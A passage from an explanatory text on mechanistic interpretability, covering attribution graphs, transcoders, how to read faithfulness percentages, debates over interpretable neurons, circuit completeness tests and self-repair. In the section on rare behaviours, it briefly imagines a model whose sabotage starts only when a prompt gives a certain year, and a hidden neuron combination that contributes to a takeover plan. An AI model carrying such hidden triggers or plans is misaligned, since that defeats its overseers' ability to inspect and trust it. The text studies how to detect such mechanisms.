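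A target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a capital feature and 1 from an error node. Its input is 6, and halving the Texas feature should lower it to 4.5. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show what produced the 1.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

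$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Finally, the researchers sort the remaining features by hand into groups called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

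Grouping features has been hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output directions and by their connections, but neither method covered all the groups they needed. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human labels more reliable. Human labels could still be wrong. From example texts alone, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected this by plotting the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, which is impossible for a feature such as one about refusing requests. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models with trained transcoders and provides an interface for annotating the graphs and intervening on features.

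### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

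In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from an otherwise identical prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Some of the other results are less informative than they look. The interventions usually held attention fixed and overwrote the MLP outputs over a range of layers. A direct effect of one feature on another is then almost bound to match the graph, because both follow from the same fixed weights. Only effects that pass through further features, or change the model's output, test the graph. The interventions were also strong. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this was necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

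### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the last word.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" and change earlier words to fit. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Because earlier words also changed, the features must influence the model before it reaches the last word.

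They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the rhyme words in the other poems, or the model may not always choose a rhyme in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports observations about their planning circuits that are similar to those for Haiku.

### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, their explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

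Without error nodes, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. They don't report this figure for Haiku, but its transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, with a normalised error of 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

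Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. The completeness score also counts influence that can be traced only part of the way. It is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% from the prompt and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because the shares multiply along the path.

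The real figures for one example graph in the 18-layer model were similar, with a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Transcoders trained separately on each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37, and their longer paths help to explain the much lower second score. Pruning then costs more, because the removed nodes count as errors. These are the figures for a graph in which the model completes an invented acronym:

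| Influence kept when pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in the two papers contain even fewer nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that mark a prompt as arithmetic.

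These scores measure only how much of the local replacement model the features account for. To compare mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and measured how their activations changed. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). Over more layers, the changes became much less similar. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism. However, one feature's influence on another in the graph did predict the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 20 prompts.

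Error nodes sometimes hide the computation researchers want to explain. When Haiku refused a request for malicious code that was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay on unless features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know that the "can't answer" features were off. They found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

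The amount of computation required also limits the method. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor for training AI models. In 2026, Barez and colleagues could list only a few applications of cross-layer transcoders beyond the original work.

### What frozen attention hides

A graph with frozen attention shows what information a head moves but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the essential step, that an induction head attends to that token because it follows "Aunt".

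The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Even some successful cases have this gap. When Haiku gives the opposite of the French word for "small", the "antonym" features seem to act on "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and the graph cannot include that change.

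The attention calculation itself suggests a remedy. Before scaling, a head's score for attending from one position to another is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix, W_QK. Writing each stream as a sum of features gives one term for every pair:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big)$$

Here f and g are the feature activations at the two positions, and d is a feature's direction. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term should pair a feature for "this word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach. But with a hundred active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues had also warned that a computation might be spread over several heads, so that no single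 head's pairs explain it. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still list extending cross-layer transcoders to attention patterns as an open question.

### Features on curved surfaces

Autoencoders and transcoders both assume that activations are sums of separate directions. The networks that add modulo 113 instead arrange numbers around circles. Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in the Mistral and Llama families of language models and, in small recurrent networks, of features that don't lie in any linear subspace.

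An autoencoder can approximate a circle only by dividing it among several features. Suppose it has twelve features, with directions 30 degrees apart, and can use only one at a time. A point halfway between two directions is 15 degrees from each, so the best reconstruction misses sin² 15° = 6.7% of the point's squared length. With 24 features, the worst error falls to 1.7%. A larger autoencoder therefore reconstructs the circle better by splitting it into more features, but no individual feature shows that they all belong to one circle.

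Something similar may happen when Haiku adds 36 and 59. In its attribution graph, one path puts the sum at roughly 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and the two combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which fits adding 9 to 9, but suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition at about the same time, starting from the geometry of the number representations, and found a method like Clock that uses several circles. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and concede that some of their harder-to-interpret features may be artefacts of the circular representation.

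*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case in Haiku. To write text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line. It represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions, and individual features are each active over one stretch of the curve. The curve describes the count as a single quantity, which a list of these features would break into pieces.

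## How to read a figure such as ninety percent

A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda's modular addition network. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit preserve 87% of a logit difference, and features supply 80% of the input to the nodes in one attribution graph. It makes no sense to rank these explanations by score, because each figure is a percentage of something different. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know what it is a percentage of, which baseline counts as zero, which inputs the researchers averaged over, and what they changed in the model before measuring.

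### Variance explained

The fraction of variance explained compares an explanation's reconstruction x̂ with the true activation x:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always gives the average scores 0%.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and its activations vary along two directions. The first tracks the question's length and has a variance of 90. The second tracks whether the answer is yes and has a variance of 10. An explanation that captures only the first direction explains 90% of the variance but misses the information about the answer, which is all in the remaining 10%. The size of a variation is a poor guide to its effect because later layers can multiply a small signal by large weights.

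The baseline can also inflate this score. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 900 and the activations vary around it with a total variance of 100, so their average squared length is 1,000. If researchers divide the error by 1,000 instead of by the variance, a reconstruction that outputs the average activation for every input scores 1 − 100/1,000 = 90%.

A few unusual tokens can also account for much of the variance. Suppose that in every 100 tokens, one has an activation whose squared distance from the average activation is 9,900, while the other 99 have a squared distance of 100 each. Reconstructing the one unusual token perfectly and using the average activation for the other 99 explains 50% of the variance.

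Researchers can compute all these figures without changing the model, so a high score is only evidence of a match. The Clock formula, for example, fitted the logits of a Pizza network fairly well.

### Loss recovered

Researchers can measure the effect on the model's predictions by putting the reconstructed activations into the model and letting it run. The prediction loss usually rises. Loss recovered expresses the result as a share of the gap between the intact model and an ablated one:

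$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the model with reconstructed activations has a loss of 3.3. The score depends heavily on how much damage the ablation does:

| Loss after ablation | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 96% |
| 5 | 1.7 / 2.0 | 85% |
| 3.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 40% |

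The explanation and its shortfall of 0.3 are the same in every row. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of about 10.8, so with a baseline of 10, most of the credit is for doing better than near-random guessing. Researchers could get the last row by ablating a single layer if the other layers mostly make up for it. Researchers avoid the ambiguity by publishing the three losses along with the percentage.

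### Mean logit difference

Averaging can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 on each of ten prompts, while a circuit has a difference of 6 on five of them and −0.6 on the other five. The circuit's average is 2.7, so its faithfulness score is 90%, even though it gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one on half the prompts.

The circuit's logit difference is off from the model's by 3 on five prompts and by 3.6 on the rest, an average of 3.3. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 on every prompt would be off by only 3. By this measure, the 90% circuit is worse than one with no preference between the answers.

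Scores above 100% have a similar cause. Suppose some heads add 5 to the logit difference and others subtract 2, which leaves 3. A circuit that includes only the heads that add scores 5/3, or 167%. Including the other heads would lower the score to 100% and make the circuit more accurate. A score of 167% is therefore an error of 67 percentage points, as a score of 33% would be. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers are among the heads that subtract.

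Loss recovered can also exceed 100%, if the explanation leaves out something that makes the model's predictions worse. Several of the formulas for modular addition scored above 100% for this reason. KL divergence avoids the problem because it measures how far the explanation's predictions are from the model's own, so any difference counts against the explanation, even one that improves the predictions.

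### Why scores for single layers do not combine

Many published scores measure one layer at a time, with the rest of the model intact. Neither averaging nor multiplying them gives a valid figure for the whole model.

Suppose two heads in different layers can each supply the right name without the other. A researcher replaces the first head with a constant, and the logit difference stays at 3. Replacing only the second has no effect either. Each replacement scores 100% on its own, although a constant is no explanation of how a head works. Replacing both heads reduces the logit difference to 0.

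The accuracy of a combined explanation depends partly on whether its parts fail on the same prompts. Suppose the explanations of two layers each give the wrong answer on 10% of prompts. Together they could be right on 90% of prompts if they fail on the same ones, but on only 80% if they fail on different ones. The figure could also be far lower, because researchers developed the second explanation on correct inputs, and it now receives slightly wrong ones from the first.

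Only an experiment that replaces all the layers at once can give a figure for the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues ran such an experiment and found a 50% match, but even their replacement model kept the original attention heads.

### Loss expressed as training compute

A seemingly small rise in loss, from 3.0 to 3.3, can be the difference between a large language model and a much smaller one, because each further reduction in loss takes much more training. Researchers can therefore ask how much computing power it would take to train a model with the higher loss.

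Suppose that the loss of models in some family is proportional to C to the power of −0.05, where C is the compute used in training. Ten times as much compute then lowers the loss by about 11%. The model that reaches a loss of 3.3 needs a fraction

$$\left(\frac{3.0}{3.3}\right)^{20} \approx 0.15$$

of the compute behind the model that reaches 3.0. An explanation that recovers 96% of the loss by one measure thus recovers 15% of the training compute by the other, and the second figure does not depend on a choice of ablation baseline.

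Gao and colleagues (2024) used this measure for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they replaced the activations at one layer with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Even this 10% overstates how well we understand the model, because it can be obtained without interpreting the features. The autoencoder supplies an exact activation for every feature, whereas a person who reads the label "Texas" knows only roughly when the feature is active and how strongly. A contributor to the online discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* estimates that human-written explanations recover approximately 0% of training compute, both for autoencoder features and for principal components, an older kind of feature that follows the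 directions of greatest variance. The contributor still considers autoencoders useful for learning specific things about a model, but each feature is a tiny part of what the model does.

Compute equivalents also have weaknesses. Researchers need the losses of many smaller models to draw the curve relating loss to compute. Two models with the same loss may also make different errors. A damaged large model might still reproduce obscure facts that no small model has learned, but make grammatical mistakes that no small model would make.

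### Behaviours too rare to affect an average

All these measures average over inputs, so a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 inputs hardly affects them. Suppose an explanation is perfect except on those rare inputs, where it raises the loss by 10. The average loss rises from 3.0 to 3.0001. With a baseline loss of 10, the explanation recovers 99.999% of the loss, and on the invented curve above it recovers 99.93% of the compute. A test on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of containing no examples of the behaviour.

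If researchers know about a behaviour, they can collect inputs that trigger it and score the explanation on those alone. But many people want interpretability to reveal unknown behaviours, such as sabotage that starts only when the prompt gives a certain year. An average score over ordinary text provides almost no evidence about these, whether it is 90% or 99.9%.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others debated the value of partial explanations in the 2023 discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Greenblatt doubted that existing explanations captured much of what makes models perform well, while Nanda was more optimistic that partial understanding could help. Their disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. An incomplete account can teach us a lot about how a model chooses between two names, but to rule out a hidden mechanism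 we need to know about the part that the account omits.

### Ninety percent of neuron poles

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, contains the field's most widely discussed percentage of that year. Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that researchers abandoned neurons too early. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have a common theme that people missed, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly without first training autoencoders. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

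His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. The percentage with a single job is higher when counting poles than when counting neurons. If 10% of poles don't have exactly one job, and each belongs to a different neuron, then 20% of neurons have such a pole. In an extreme case, 100% of poles could have one job even though every neuron has two unrelated jobs, one when positive and one when negative.

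The result also depends on how researchers treat weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. Ignoring the weak activations makes the neuron look simpler. Looking at strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He notes that these samples were small and warns against treating any of these numbers as precise.

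Each percentage is the share of parts that seem to have one job. None of them measures how much of the model's behaviour the descriptions reproduce. A model could have 90% understandable poles while the other 10% had most of the influence on some important output.

The essay also reports that 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer of an image model are easily interpretable, compared with almost none when researchers first studied InceptionV1. The higher figure comes from new networks that Cammarata trained with an improved architecture. This is evidence that architecture affects how interpretable neurons are, but it doesn't make InceptionV1's last layer interpretable.

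### Why the earlier figure of 1.7% is not comparable

Cammarata contrasts the 90% with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the project. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and a scoring procedure tested how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, so the 1.7% must come from a looser criterion.

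The two headline figures measure different things in different models. The 2023 figure concerns whole neurons in GPT-2 and depends on whether GPT-4 could write an explanation that predicted their activity. The 2026 figure concerns poles in Qwen3-32B and depends on whether their activity has a common theme. A neuron with one job that GPT-4 failed to describe in 2023 would count against the first figure and in favour of the second. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi makes the same objection to the comparison, although he considers the essay an important contribution.

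A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error would typically move this figure by at most about four percentage points, so it can't account for the gap. But the meaning of "interpretable" changed along with the tools, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each change contributed.

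### What counts as one job

Cammarata's best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He noticed that both are roughly V-shaped. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

The same outlet says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Whether the neuron counts as having one job or at least two therefore depends on whether we describe it by that shape or by the objects it detects. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports Nanda's complaint that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples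 still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall outlook for interpretability.

People are good at finding themes after the fact, so a theme should also predict something new. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them. If "products of Italy" is the right description, the neuron should also respond to Italian cheese and ignore German sports cars. If it responds only to the original list, the theme is a coincidence.

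Researchers can also define a neuron's function by its effect on the model instead of by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) takes this approach. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" both times.

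Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a percentage of cases, not of neurons or poles, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's figure. A neuron that promotes "John" in one text and "banana" in another would not count toward the 1%, because it never contributes both concepts at once.

### The technical paper

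Goodfire published the promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results can't directly confirm the 90% for Qwen3-32B. They traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its uses into "modes". According to the abstract, the majority of neurons have either a single mode or one mode that is overwhelmingly important causally, but a majority could be much less than 90%.

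This is still a better basis than judging a neuron by the texts that activate it, because it considers what the neuron does in the network. Tigges and colleagues also tested their written descriptions of neurons, with results of 95% and 73%.

The 95% is the accuracy of a judge model that used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text makes this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron responds only to sinking boats, but its description is "boats". The description would still separate most passages that activate the neuron from random ones, since few random passages mention boats. Passages about boats that stay afloat would be a harder test.

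The 73% comes from an experiment in which Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted an activation simulated from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron is highly active, this undid 73% of the damage they counted as restorable. Suppose ablation does 10 units of damage, 6 of them restorable, and the simulation undoes 4.4. That is 73% of the restorable damage but 44% of the total. Readers need both numbers to judge how much the description leaves out.

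Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In the paper's most quoted result, which concerns sparsity, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts for each run of the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the experiment left alone another expert, which is active for every token. Once this shared expert counts too, the experiment keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

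On the invented curve used earlier, a 2.9% rise in loss would make the model equivalent to one trained with about 56% of the compute. The true figure for this model could be quite different, but the example shows why a small percentage rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a small drop in ability.

inneratom-ai also repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By that measure, larger models are simpler. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Someone who has to explain one prediction would find the larger model harder. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in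 one of them.

Experts may look simple partly because of the router. If a router sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons will look selective because they rarely receive other kinds of token. In two mixture-of-experts models, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on the identity of the token. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

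The choice of texts could matter as much as the choice of neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, such as new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random nonsense, tokens that make models behave strangely, and attempts to bypass safety training. A neuron may do one thing on ordinary text and another on these inputs, which are so rare in ordinary text that the second behavior would barely affect an average.

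### From neurons to a whole computation

Even if 90% of individual neurons can be understood, the share of complete computations that can be understood may be smaller. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and each has an independent 90% chance of being understood. The chance of understanding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real neurons are not independent, however. Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved part helps with its neighbours. He expects this effect to be important, so understanding a whole network might be easier than understanding only the parts of interest.

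According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers could understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that their explanation is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The description of each neuron would be correct but would leave out its role in the plan.

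## Finding what a circuit leaves out

A circuit can reproduce most of a model's logit difference and still lack parts the model uses. To find them, researchers compare the circuit with the model under conditions the faithfulness score didn't cover. They start by ablating the same parts in both. Then they compare the two on prompts the model gets wrong, prompts where the circuit does worst, and text unlike the prompts used to find the circuit.

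### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues found parts missing from their IOI circuit by ablating all three name mover heads at once. These heads write the correct name to the output, so the logit difference should have dropped sharply, but it fell by only 5%. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the name. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly copied the wrong one.

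Ablating heads one at a time can easily miss such backups, because removing one changes little while the name movers are working.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a test called completeness. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside circuit C is ablated, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit without a set of parts K. A circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

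$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every set K taken from the circuit. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone, and has a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit that includes only one of them also gets 3.5, so its faithfulness is perfect. But if researchers remove that mechanism from both, the circuit falls to 0 while the model stays at 3.5.

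Trying every K is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets, each class of heads, and ten sets built head by head to maximise the score. The random sets and the classes gave small scores. The optimised sets scored up to 3.09, close to the model's whole logit difference of 3.56, so the IOI circuit fails the test. The optimised sets mixed heads from several classes, and most had no obvious interpretation.

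Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit looks better on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, but the optimised sets gave similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

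Minimality tests for superfluous parts. For every part v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. K is there because of parts like the backup heads, which look useless until the name movers are gone. In the IOI circuit, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's. That is a low bar, especially since the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

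### Counterexamples to completeness and minimality

In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván showed that these formulas can give strange results. In one example, part A does the first half of a task and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second, but B₁ normally suppresses B₂. A score of 1 means perfect performance.

| Circuit | Score | Part removed from circuit and model | Circuit's new score | Model's new score |
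|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B₁ | 1 | B₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B₂ | 1 | B₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B₁, B₂ | 1 | B₁ | 1 | 1 |

Only the last circuit is complete. The second has a perfect score even though B₂ does nothing in the intact model, because ablating B₁ switches B₂ on. Niels and Iván say there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include its backups. B₂ is arguably unnecessary for explaining how the intact model reaches its answer, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about it.

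In their other example, A does the whole task by itself, and two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit containing all three parts passes the minimality test because removing either constant alone ruins the answer, even though removing both would not affect it. If researchers treat the two constants as a single part, the test correctly shows that this part is unnecessary, so the result depends on how finely they divide the model. Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of groups as well as single parts.

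The circuit made of A and +1 fails the completeness test, and removing +1 makes it complete. It fails because K, the set of parts the test removes, can be empty, and the incompleteness score is then the difference in performance between the circuit and the model. Any unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, even if its problem is an extra part. The test also never adds anything from outside the circuit, so a bad score doesn't show which addition would help.

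### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate when an earlier part is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested for it in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

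For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually be larger because an ablation also removes information that later layers use. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

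Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text instead. They defined

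$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Layer normalisation causes part of this repair. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, including 0.5 from the head, and the ablation increases the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or MLP block has compensated for the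 missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because the measurements are so noisy.

Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the neurons that contributed most to the repair varied between tokens, and no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so researchers can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

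Rushing and Nanda think most circuit discovery still works despite self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated head. It only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones, and a very important head usually still looks important after partial repair. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching. Comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of ablating it can also help detect self-repair, since a large direct effect with a small ablation effect suggests that a later component is compensating.

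Some of this cancelling also happens without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of the seven model families they studied. The average cosine similarity between adjacent contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. In such a model, ablating one layer also changes how much the next layer corrects. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in IOI.

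### Heads that push against the right answer

ACDC missed the two negative name movers in IOI when it used the logit difference as its metric. These heads lower the logit of the correct name. Judging from IOI prompts alone, they look like a defect in the model, and it is hard to see why training would produce them.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found the reason by studying one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, because models often copy words from the text so far. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. On IOI prompts the copied name is the right answer, so the head lowers the logit of the right answer.

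To test this account, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the head's direct output that suppresses words the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence on a scale where mean-ablating the head counts as 0%.

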